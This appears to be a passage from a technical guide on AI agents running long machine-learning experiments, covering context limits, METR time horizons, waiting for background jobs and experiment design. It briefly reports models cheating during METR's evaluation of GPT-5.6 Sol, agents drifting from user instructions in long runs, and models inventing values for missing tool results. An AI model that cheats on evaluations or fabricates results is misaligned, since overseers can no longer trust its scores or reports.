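The harness reports those errors. An unnoticed error is worse, since every later step builds on it. The arithmetic also treats steps as independent, and they often aren't. An agent that has misunderstood the task will probably make many related mistakes, while one on the right track may make few from then on. Yang and colleagues found that successful runs tended to be shorter, with a median of 12 steps, compared with an average of 21 for unsuccessful ones.

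A run also ends when the context window is full. If each cycle adds 2,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window, the size of Claude 3 Opus's, fills after 100 cycles, and a million-token window fills after 500. Because the harness sends the entire history each time, the model processes about 10 million tokens over the first 100 cycles, although the transcript never exceeds 200,000.

The usual remedy is to shorten the history before sending it, so that the model chooses its action from a condensed version of cₜ. SWE-agent uses a fixed rule that keeps the last five results in full, replaces each older one with a single line, and keeps all of the agent's actions. It solved 18.0% of the 300 problems with this rule and 15.0% with the full history. The difference is only nine problems, but it suggests that removing old results can help the model even before the window is full, perhaps because old views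 of a file no longer match the file.

Harnesses can also use summaries the model writes, as chat products do. A summary can keep what a fixed rule would throw away, such as the reason for abandoning an approach. But the model has to predict what will matter later, and it can be wrong. It might reduce steps 1 to 5 in the example above to "Fixed the crash with no warm-up". If the loss later looks odd, the agent will have to open the file again to see what it changed.

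Agents can keep exact details in note files. The agent in the warm-up example could record the settings and final loss of each run in a text file and read it back after the transcript has been summarized. Notes take up almost no space in the context window until the agent opens them, and they remain available after the run ends. They help only if the agent opens them, so the harness or its instructions must tell the agent that they exist. A mistaken note can cause lasting problems, because the agent may treat it as fact long after the evidence has left the transcript.

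During long runs, an agent can also drift away from the user's instructions, as happened in the shadow evaluations discussed under open-ended research. The instructions come at the beginning, and after hundreds of cycles they make up a tiny part of the text. A summary may keep the goal but drop a condition, such as "change nothing except the warm-up". The agent can then competently compare the wrong two runs. A harness can reduce this risk by reinserting the original instructions, word for word, after each summary.

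### METR's time horizon

The number of steps is a poor measure of what an agent can do, because one agent may need 20 steps where another needs 200. METR instead measures how long its tasks take people. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced this measure in the 2025 paper quoted above, and METR has published values for new models on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

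*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the current version of METR's time-horizon measurement, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR first times about four professionals on each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.

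Then METR runs the agent on each task, typically six times, and fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers that METR fits for each model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero at p = 0.5, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 the odds are four to one and the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

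METR's first values for GPT-5, which tdo relayed in the thread mentioned above, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.56, which means that each doubling of task length divided the odds of success by about 1.8.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in far less than two hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

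Horizons have grown quickly. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reached about 5 hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March this already seemed to her much too conservative.

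She doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, though, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, and the human times for those are more often guesses. According to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the upper end is so high because METR needs failed tasks to set an upper limit on the estimate, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

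In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview was still the newest entry in August. METR had tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on just five tasks. A good starting point for the newest evidence is METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

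The lower part of the scale has a problem too. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in log₂ t with a flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

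The strongest criticism is that the tasks differ from real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, and he quotes METR's own list of differences. All the tasks are scored automatically, none involves other agents, and very few punish mistakes heavily, so an agent has more chance to recover before errors accumulate. METR agrees with much of this. It reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests.

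In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam goes further, writing that the length of tasks AI could complete at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a good reason not to extend METR's line to real research projects. It is weaker evidence against the measurements, which METR presents as results on well-specified tasks.

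### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The calculation with 99% per step has an equivalent in METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon T₅₀ as its half-life:

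p(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of t = T₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322 times the 50% horizon. Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

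METR's published values allow a simple test. All of these come from its original suite:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, constant rate | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min | 0.09 |

Ord had only the first row when he wrote, and he considered 0.25 close enough to 0.322, given the noise. For Claude Opus 4.5, his model's prediction is more than three times too high. All three ratios are below 0.322, and so are those in METR's original paper, which found 80% horizons a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% ones. Random noise would have put some of these ratios above 0.322.

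In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord relies on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution:

p(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The parameter s sets the time scale, and k sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon should be 0.15 times the 50% horizon. This predicts 21 minutes for GPT-5, which fits fairly well, but it still predicts 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, whose actual 80% horizon is 27 minutes. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, closer to the human value, which would have explained the gap. Its fitted k was similar to that of other models, and he says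 he is "pretty puzzled by this".

The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies about 15 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that its 99% horizons are about 20 times longer. The data aren't enough to determine which curve is right, so nobody knows how long a task these agents can do with 99% reliability.

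A falling curve of this kind also does not show that an individual run becomes safer as it goes on. Half of all tasks might be easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, while the failure rate stays constant within each task. The overall success rate would then be 74% for tasks of 10 minutes, 47% for tasks of one hour and 44% for tasks of two hours. It drops steeply and then levels off because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks but still completes most of the long easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that tasks of equal length do differ this much.

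*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve alone cannot separate the two explanations, because any logistic curve of METR's type that fits a falling or constant failure rate within tasks fits a rising one equally well. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Two runs would agree only as often as two tosses of the same biased coin if all tasks of a given length were alike, and more often if the tasks differed. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs of a model on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, against about 60% if the runs were independent.

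Using this agreement, Zhao finds evidence against a constant or falling failure rate for five leading models in METR's older data, so the risk of failure may even rise during a task. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. The result also rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, such as that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. The same pattern could appear if human time is only a loose measure of difficulty. To address these problems, Zhao proposes running agents on the same task at several lengths.

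## Waiting for results

In the trajectory above, each observation arrived within seconds of the action. When an agent starts a full training run, the command returns at once with a message such as "job 4127 started", but the loss will not be available for another six hours. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this delay a "temporal gap" and argues that research on mathematics and programming has largely hidden the problem, because in those tasks the work usually finishes when the agent's action does.

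The simple loop in the last section handles such delays badly. It runs the model again as soon as the command returns, and it treats a reply without a tool call as the end of the run. The model therefore has to make another tool call, even if it has nothing useful to do, or end the run before the result is ready. Like a chat-style model, it also cannot tell how long it has waited unless the software adds the time to its input.

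### Ways to wait, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to *block*, which means the harness returns nothing to the model until the job ends. This uses no tokens and needs no judgement from the model. But the agent can do nothing else for six hours, and it cannot notice after ten minutes that the loss is rising. Many harnesses also put a time limit on each command, which a long job will exceed.

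With *polling*, the agent checks the job repeatedly. Suppose its transcript already holds 50,000 tokens and each check adds 200. Checking every minute for six hours adds 72,000 tokens over 360 checks, and most of them only report that the job is still running. Because the harness sends the whole transcript each time, the model processes about 31 million tokens. Checking every ten minutes reduces this to about 1.9 million, but the agent learns of the result five minutes late on average. Providers make repeated text cheaper by keeping the processed transcript in a *prompt cache* for a short time, but this doesn't free any space in the context window. She and colleagues add that the redundant observations make it harder for the model to reason about the useful ones.

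The agent can also choose how long to *sleep* and check once afterwards, which wastes little if the estimate is good. She and colleagues argue that language models have an advantage over simple statistics in making these estimates, because a model can infer from a command that a huge software package will take longer to download than a small one, whereas an average over past downloads treats them alike. An agent can often measure a job's speed as well. If 100 training steps take 20 seconds, 128,000 steps should take about seven hours. But if the job crashes in its first minute, the agent sleeps for seven hours before it finds the error. Checking once soon after the start avoids most of this waste.

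A *wake-up signal* removes the need for an estimate. The harness stops calling the model until an event occurs, such as the job ending or a new line appearing in the job's log. The model uses no tokens in the meantime, but the harness has to keep running. A job that hangs may never produce the event, so a timer is still useful as a backup.

Finally, the agent can do other work while it waits, such as writing the script that will plot the results. This is the only method that gets work done during the six hours, but the agent must remember what is pending and not start anything that depends on it.

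### How a coding agent does it

Claude Code combines most of these methods. According to Anthropic, when Claude runs a command in the background, the harness immediately returns a task ID and writes the command's output to a file that Claude can read later. If an ordinary command reaches its time limit, the harness moves it to the background instead of stopping it, unless the command starts with `sleep`.

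Background commands have no time limit in an interactive local terminal session, but in an unattended session the harness stops them when they reach a time limit. An overnight training run supervised by an agent could therefore end early for reasons unrelated to the training. Claude Code also stops its background tasks when it exits.

Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes a tool for wake-ups called Monitor, which runs a command in the background and passes each line of its output to the model. In the warm-up example, the agent could monitor a small script that prints a line only if the job ends or the loss becomes invalid. Anthropic says using Monitor is often faster and uses fewer tokens than repeating a prompt at intervals.

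Claude can also set its own timer in a mode called `/loop`, which repeats a prompt after a delay that Claude chooses, from one minute to one hour. Claude chooses shorter delays when a build is about to finish and longer ones when nothing is pending. It therefore wakes at least five times before a six-hour run ends. If Claude neither sets the next delay nor ends the loop, the harness wakes it once more after about 20 minutes. If Claude again does neither, the harness ends the loop.

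A prompt scheduled with these timers waits until Claude has finished its current turn, and if several runs come due in the meantime, it runs only once. In a background session, the loop stops if the program isn't running when the next wake-up is due, for example after a crash. To reduce costs, Anthropic starts each repetition of a five-minute schedule 15 seconds early, before the five-minute prompt cache expires.

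Anthropic also offers scheduled tasks that run on its own servers, so the user can close the laptop. They can start at set times, after an event on the code-hosting site GitHub, or when another program sends a request. A training script could send that request as its last step. The new run would begin from a saved prompt and a set of repositories, so the agent would need notes in files to know why it started the experiment.

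### Choosing how long to sleep

She and her colleagues tested whether models can learn to choose good sleeping times. They simulated three operations on a cluster of servers: updating a program (35 seconds on average), restarting a service (45 seconds) and adding servers to a database (55 seconds). The actual times varied randomly. After each command, the model could sleep for a chosen time or check the status, which was either "pending" or "done". Its prompt listed how long it had slept and how often it had checked in earlier episodes.

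They scored each episode as follows, with lower scores being better:

score = N_check × exp((T_confirm − T_true) / T_true)

Here N_check is the number of checks, T_true is when the operation really finished, and T_confirm is when the agent found out. For an operation that takes 45 seconds, the formula gives:

| What the agent does | Checks | Finds out at | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeps exactly 45 seconds | 1 | 45 s | 1.00 |
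| Sleeps 60 seconds | 1 | 60 s | 1.40 |
| Sleeps 40 seconds, checks, sleeps 10 more | 2 | 50 s | 2.24 |
| Sleeps 90 seconds | 1 | 90 s | 2.72 |
| Checks every 10 seconds | 5 | 50 s | 5.59 |

A second check doubles an agent's score, and so does being 69% late with a single check. Lower scores are better, so an agent does better by sleeping a little too long than by waking too early and having to check again.

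Four models took the test for 12 episodes each. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long, safe sleeps and shortened them as their history grew. GPT-5.1 scored well from the start and improved little, which She and colleagues attribute to good initial estimates. Qwen3-Next, a smaller model with openly available weights, also had competitive scores, but it slept for 60 seconds every time.

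The fixed 60-second sleep worked because it suited the durations in the simulation. At the three average durations, it scores 2.04, 1.40 and 1.10, always with a single check. She and colleagues had put bounds on the durations, and they describe 60 seconds as enough to cover the longest. Without those bounds, roughly a third of the slowest operations would have taken more than a minute. The same sleep would do badly with much longer or shorter operations. It would need ten checks and score 10 for an operation that takes 10 minutes, and it would score about 60,000 for one that takes 5 seconds. A good score in this test therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything about time.

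The improvement of Gemini and Claude is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their prompt included a recommended strategy of making a cautious first guess, then reducing it by perhaps 10–20% after each success. She and colleagues acknowledge that this strategy came from experts.

In a longer test, another model, Kimi K2, went wrong by following the history. Over 24 episodes, Kimi gradually reduced its sleep for the service restart from 90 seconds to 45, then concluded that the system had become more efficient and chose 40. But the average restart time had not changed, and the falling numbers in the history were the sleep times Kimi had chosen. With an average restart time of 45 seconds, about two in three restarts would still be running after 40 seconds, ignoring the time the model takes to write its reply.

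She and her colleagues found that a model sometimes spends so long writing out its reasoning that the operation finishes before the model has requested any sleep.

The simulation leaves out network delays and competition for the servers, as the paper notes. Its operations also never fail, so an early check is always wasted, whereas in a real training run it might reveal a crash. The waits are short, so an agent that oversleeps by a third loses only 15 seconds, compared with two hours on a six-hour run. None of the studies in this section made an agent wait hours for a job it had started itself. The tests of open-ended research come closer, though some agents in them finished with time and budget left.

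### Knowing the time is not enough

The study by Cheng and colleagues, in which models decided whether to look something up again, suggests that a clock does not solve much of the problem. Each conversation had three versions, with different delays before the last question. The delays averaged 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours in fast-changing scenarios, such as stock trading, and 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months in slow-changing ones.

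Most of the 18 models checked more often both when people thought the information was stale and when they thought it was fresh. A model that understood the timestamps would have checked less often in the second case. These models also checked more often in longer conversations, even when the delays were similar, so they may have been judging time by the number of messages. An agent with this habit could reread a file it had read two minutes and thirty commands ago, but rely on a status report from before a six-hour wait.

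The models mostly did not use the timing information they were given. Most scored no better even when the software stated the delay outright, as in "2 minutes passed", so arithmetic was not the difficulty. No model gained more than about four percentage points. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' written reasoning texts contained a timestamp.

A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but few others. Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained five small open models on 50 of the scenarios, and all five improved greatly on the other 26, so developers could plausibly fix the problem through training, at least for choices like these. The study used conversations in which a user came back after a delay, so it provides only indirect evidence about an agent waiting for its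 own job.

### Working on something else

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use the time they spend waiting for results. Each of its 712 problems gives the model two or three separate tasks at once. One task might be to compare two files and then rename one of them, and another might be to turn a list of numbers into text and then clean up that text. The model makes one tool call per turn, and the result arrives late. A good agent starts the first task, works on the second while it waits, and returns to the first when the result arrives. It still has to do the steps within each task in order, since it can't clean up text it hasn't received.

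A problem counts as solved only if the model completes every task in it. GPT-4.1 did best of the 19 models, solving 38% of the problems, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32%. GPT-5 solved 31%, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 1%. These models were all fairly old when the paper came out.

The low scores partly reflect the strict scoring. GPT-4.1 completed 67% of the individual tasks. If its successes were independent, it would complete both tasks in 45% of the two-task problems and all three in 30% of the others, or about 36% overall, which is close to its actual score. To see the effect of the delay, one needs the same model's score without it. For four models, Shi and colleagues' figures allow this comparison:

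| Model | Problems solved, immediate results | Problems solved, delayed results |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 15.9% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.7% | 31.0% |

The delay more than halved the scores of the three weaker models, while Qwen2.5-72B lost a little over a fifth of its score. The typical error was to continue the same task before its result had arrived, sometimes with made-up values for the missing ones. In the warm-up example, an agent that did this would write its conclusion before the training run had produced a loss. Models also forgot tasks, especially smaller models, or called a tool that belonged to a different task.

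Some small models switched between tasks often but scored badly because they lost track of what each task needed next. DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed on one task for longer stretches and still reached 29%, one of the best scores among the open models.

The effect of longer delays is less clear. With a delay of two turns, GPT-4.1 fell from 38% to 26%, but Qwen-Max rose from 26% to 31%. The test measures delays in turns, not seconds, so a model only has to identify which results are missing and needs no sense of duration. The paper's example prompt instructs the model to make one function call in every turn but lists no action for waiting, which may sometimes have left a model with nothing sensible to do.

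### Watching and thinking at once

An agent that switches between tasks still does one thing at a time. AsyncLLM, the framework by Yakushev and colleagues, instead runs the same model in several concurrent processes. One might monitor a log while another analyzes a suspicious entry and a third writes the report. The processes share memory instead of sending each other messages.

The shared memory consists of the intermediate results that a language model stores for each token it has processed, so that it need not compute them again. AsyncLLM divides these into blocks, and each process sees the blocks it needs, in whatever order suits it. The obstacle is that a model also takes each token's position into account, and the position changes when the blocks come in a different order. Many models encode position as a rotation ρ. When they compare a new token at position i with a stored one at position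 j, only the distance between the two matters:

⟨ρ(q, i), ρ(k, j)⟩ = ⟨ρ(q, i − j), k⟩

Here q and k are the vectors for the new token and the stored token. The software can therefore leave the stored blocks unchanged and rotate only the new token's vector. When one process writes something, the others can use it at their next token without rereading the text.

Yakushev and colleagues used existing Qwen models and gave them no training for the particular tasks. The most relevant test for waiting agents has 34 problems in which the agent reads a running program's log and looks for faults such as memory leaks. These are the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where a *pass* is one run of the model, in which each active process can produce a token:

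| Agent | Faults identified correctly | Passes | Share of the log seen before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, then answers | 21 of 34 | 8,452 | 100% |
| One process, may answer early | 16 of 34 | 6,641 | 59% |
| One process, may skip parts of the log | 9 of 34 | 3,686 | 66% |
| AsyncLLM | 19 of 34 | 3,837 | 55% |

AsyncLLM answered after reading about half of the log and missed only two more faults than the agent that read it all. With so few problems, that difference could easily be chance. The number of passes overstates how much computation AsyncLLM saved, because a pass counts once even when several processes each produce a token in it. About two processes were active on average, so AsyncLLM probably generated nearly as many tokens as the agent that read everything, and it saved time more than computation.

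The result also depended on the prompt. Without an extra paragraph of instructions to consider only resource problems and keep its reasoning short, the model spent time on unrelated entries, fell behind the log and got less than 10% right. Yakushev and colleagues gave the same paragraph to all the agents in the table.

In other tests, AsyncLLM agents played two scenarios of the video game Doom and reacted much faster than an agent that paused to reason before each move. They also commented on football videos, and were better at choosing when to speak than a model trained for video streams. Yakushev and colleagues warn that a fast process may take a harmful action before the slower one has finished reasoning about it.

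For now, the method requires control over the software that runs the model. Someone who can use Claude or GPT only through the company's servers cannot rearrange the model's memory, so they have to use background jobs and wake-ups.

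## How an agent runs an experiment

An agent can run experiments if it can start a training run, wait for it to finish and read the loss. An *experiment* here is an action an agent takes to find out which of several possible answers is true. Editing code, running it and reading the output is not necessarily an experiment, because agents also do this to fix a bug or tune a setting.

### Debugging, raising a score and testing a hypothesis

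In *debugging*, an agent changes its code until it works. For example, the agent that fixed the division by zero in `schedule.py` didn't need to compare explanations, because the error message showed which line failed. The agent was done once the script ran.

An agent *raises a score by trial* when it makes a change, measures the result and keeps the change if the score improves. The results can be very useful even if the agent doesn't know why a change worked. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Che, Thavarajah and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks and had it search for cheaper ways to make protein without living cells. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and lowered the cost of a test protein from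 $698 to $422 per gram. People only prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. GPT-5 also formulated hypotheses between rounds, but the savings don't depend on whether those hypotheses were true.

An agent *tests a hypothesis* when its goal is to find out which answer is true, so a disappointing result can be as informative as a good one. In the trajectory, the agent should write down the rival answers before it sees the result, and run a comparison whose outcome depends on which one is true. Its conclusion should follow from the result, even if the result is disappointing.

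An agent that is only raising a score can easily seem to be testing hypotheses. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces notes on the changes that one automated search kept, including "warmdown 0.5→0.7 (more cooldown helps)". Warmdown is the period at the end of training when the learning rate falls. The words in brackets read like a confirmed hypothesis, but the search showed only that the score improved, which could have happened for another reason or by luck.

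An agent that lists possible explanations for a result still has to test them. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), a model wrote that an unclear measurement might reflect a frequency error, drift or too little signal. It would need another measurement to distinguish between these explanations. The agent in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) made such a measurement during an unattended run of 20.8 hours. It first detected a magnetic signal from hydrogen nuclei after 61 minutes. Within another 12 minutes, it had measured again with the pump that strengthens such signals switched off, and confirmed that detection depended on the pump.

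### The warm-up question as an experiment

Earlier, the agent trained once with a 1,000-step warm-up, which ended at a loss of 3.31, and once with a 5,000-step warm-up, which ended at 3.28. Comparing these two runs is a weak experiment because runs with identical settings also end at different losses if their *random seeds* differ. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the training data. If losses from identical settings have a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028, so a gap of 0.03 could easily be chance.

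A better version goes through seven steps: question, design, code, run, wait, read and revise.

The agent needs a question narrow enough to answer with the available runs, such as whether raising the warm-up from 1,000 to 5,000 steps lowers a particular model's final loss at a fixed peak learning rate and run length. It writes down the possible answers and rival explanations for why the loss might fall. The model might need a gentle start, or the peak learning rate might be too high, in which case anything that lowers the rate would help.

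To separate these reasons, the agent tests a 1,000-step warm-up (the *baseline*), a 5,000-step warm-up, and a 1,000-step warm-up with a lower peak rate. If the gentle start is what matters, the lower peak should help less than the longer warm-up. The agent runs each setting with five seeds. The standard error of the difference between two averages is then 0.02 × √(2/5), or about 0.013, so the agent decides in advance to count only differences above 0.025, about two standard errors.

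The design also needs a stopping rule, such as finishing all 15 runs before comparing anything. An agent that checks after every seed and stops as soon as the difference looks significant will more often report a difference that doesn't exist. With five checks at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

The 15 runs take six hours each, or 90 hours on one machine. Shorter runs would save time, but they could wrongly favour the shorter warm-up, as in Topollai and Choromanska's comparison.

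Most of the coding is ordinary debugging, which the agent should finish before the real runs begin. If it changes the training code halfway through, it has to repeat the finished runs, or the comparison will mix the effect of the warm-up with the effect of the fix.

Research harnesses such as *Athanor* (2026) start these runs as background jobs, described in the last section. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) must add to a log before it submits each job. If it writes down a prediction there, a reader can later check what it expected.

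Suppose the average losses are 3.31 for the baseline, 3.28 for the longer warm-up and 3.29 for the lower peak. The longer warm-up beat the baseline by more than 0.025, so the agent can report that the longer warm-up lowered the loss. But the lower peak is within 0.025 of both other settings, so the agent cannot say why the longer warm-up helped. Separating 3.28 from 3.29 by two standard errors would take about 32 seeds per setting. The agent should probably revise the design instead, for example by trying several lower peak rates.

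A written log helps an agent revise its approach. In *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026), an agent searches for faster ways to compute the shapes of molecules, and it logs each hypothesis, code change, interpretation and next experiment. If a promising idea fails, the agent's instructions let it try up to three further repairs before reassessing the idea, so that it doesn't spend too long tuning settings.

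### Keep or revert, and search trees

Most automated research on machine learning so far tries to raise a score. The simplest version is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in 2026. Its three main files are a data preparation script that never changes, about 630 lines of model and training code, and a person's instructions. The agent edits the training code and trains the model for a fixed time, such as the five minutes mentioned in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. It keeps the change if the loss is lower on *validation* data, which is text kept out of training. Otherwise, it restores the old version. It then tries another change, and can continue all night unless someone stops it.

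This is greedy hill-climbing. The agent only moves to a version that scores better, so it cannot pass through a worse version to reach a much better one. For example, a new optimizer might help only with a different learning rate, but the loop may discard it after one bad run. A five-minute limit would likewise penalize a longer warm-up that only improves results later.

Other systems arrange their attempts in a *search tree*. Each node is a version of the code with its score, and each branch is an edit, so the system can return to any earlier version. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how two well-known systems choose which version to work on next. AIDE writes several first drafts and then usually improves the version with the best score, though with a set probability it tries to repair a randomly chosen version that crashed. AI Scientist-v2, known for a paper that passed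 peer review at a workshop, divides its budget into four stages: 10% for a basic implementation, 20% for tuning settings, 50% for new ideas and 20% for refinement. The refinement stage includes *ablations*, which remove parts to see whether they mattered. Within a stage, the system always continues from the best version. The model also keeps a journal of successes and failures, which the harness adds to the prompt when the model writes code.

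AIDE and AI Scientist-v2 both search more greedily than the word "tree" suggests. If an edit to AIDE's best version makes it worse, AIDE normally returns to the old version, which is still the best, as autoresearch would. The additional breadth comes mainly from AIDE's separate drafts and repairs, and from AI Scientist-v2's stages and journal.

### What FML-bench found

Research systems usually come with their own code editors and other software, so a better score may not come from a better way of searching. FML-bench gives six systems the same editor, the same software for running experiments and the same model, GPT-5.4, so that they differ only in their rules for choosing what to try next.

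In each of its 18 tasks, the agent starts from an established machine learning method, such as one for classifying images with few labels, and tries to improve it. Every system had 100 steps per task, in three separate rounds. Zou and colleagues measured the improvement on held-out test data as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible scores, so for accuracy, 0.19 means 19 percentage points. They later added a seventh system, their own AdaptiveSearch.

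| System | How it searches | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Keep or revert, then several branches once progress stalls | 0.208 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Tree in four stages, with a journal | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Keep or revert | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree from several drafts, with repairs | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Populations of programs that change and compete | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, each tried in a single chain | 0.132 |
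| AIRA | Tree that balances good scores against less-explored versions | 0.132 |

Autoresearch, the simplest of the seven systems, nearly matched the elaborate AI Scientist-v2. Zou and colleagues suggest that its performance depends on how often small changes help. It came first on the half of the tasks where small changes often helped, and sixth on the half where they rarely did. AdaptiveSearch was in the top two on both halves. Systems that used more tokens did not do better.

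But the gaps at the top of the table are too small to rank the systems. On one task, AI Scientist-v2 averaged 0.349 with a spread of 0.339 between rounds. If these spreads are standard deviations, its overall mean has a standard error of about 0.013. Its lead of 0.015 over AIDE could therefore be chance, and so could AdaptiveSearch's lead over AI Scientist-v2. The top systems' lead over AI Scientist v1 is much larger than the noise. Zou and colleagues also removed parts of each system other than its search method, such as literature review and averaging over several seeds, and they acknowledge that the complete systems might do better.

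### The best of 20 useless changes

Suppose an agent tries 20 changes to the training script, and none of them has any effect on the expected loss. It runs each one once. The baseline's true loss is 3.31, known from many runs, and the noise again has a standard deviation of 0.02. About half of the changes will appear to help. The agent picks the best, whose expected advantage in standard deviations is

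E[best of n] = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below x. For n = 20 this gives 1.87. The winning change therefore appears to lower the loss by about 0.037, to 3.273, which is more than the supposed benefit of the longer warm-up. A single change chosen in advance would do this well by luck only about 3% of the time. With 100 useless changes, the best one's expected advantage rises to 2.5 standard deviations.

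The agent can catch the mistake by re-running the change with new seeds. Five new runs won't benefit from the lucky seed, so they will average about 3.31, with a standard error of 0.009. The agent should judge the change by these runs alone, because the original run was selected only for its extreme result.

Without the re-run, the keep-or-revert loop keeps a useless change and sets the score to beat at 3.273. If the next change really lowers the loss by 0.02, a single run has only about a 19% chance of beating that score, so the loop will probably revert the improvement.

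The same reasoning gives a check on autoresearch itself. Garry's List reports a session in which Karpathy's agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes, and claims that every rejected change "was correctly discarded". If all the changes had been useless, the kth run overall, counting the baseline as the first, would still have been the best so far with probability 1/k. The loop would therefore have kept

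1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/84 ≈ 4

changes by luck alone, whatever the size of the noise. Fifteen is far more than four, so the agent almost certainly found real improvements. But with one run per change, nobody can say which of the 15 were real, or whether all 68 others deserved rejection.

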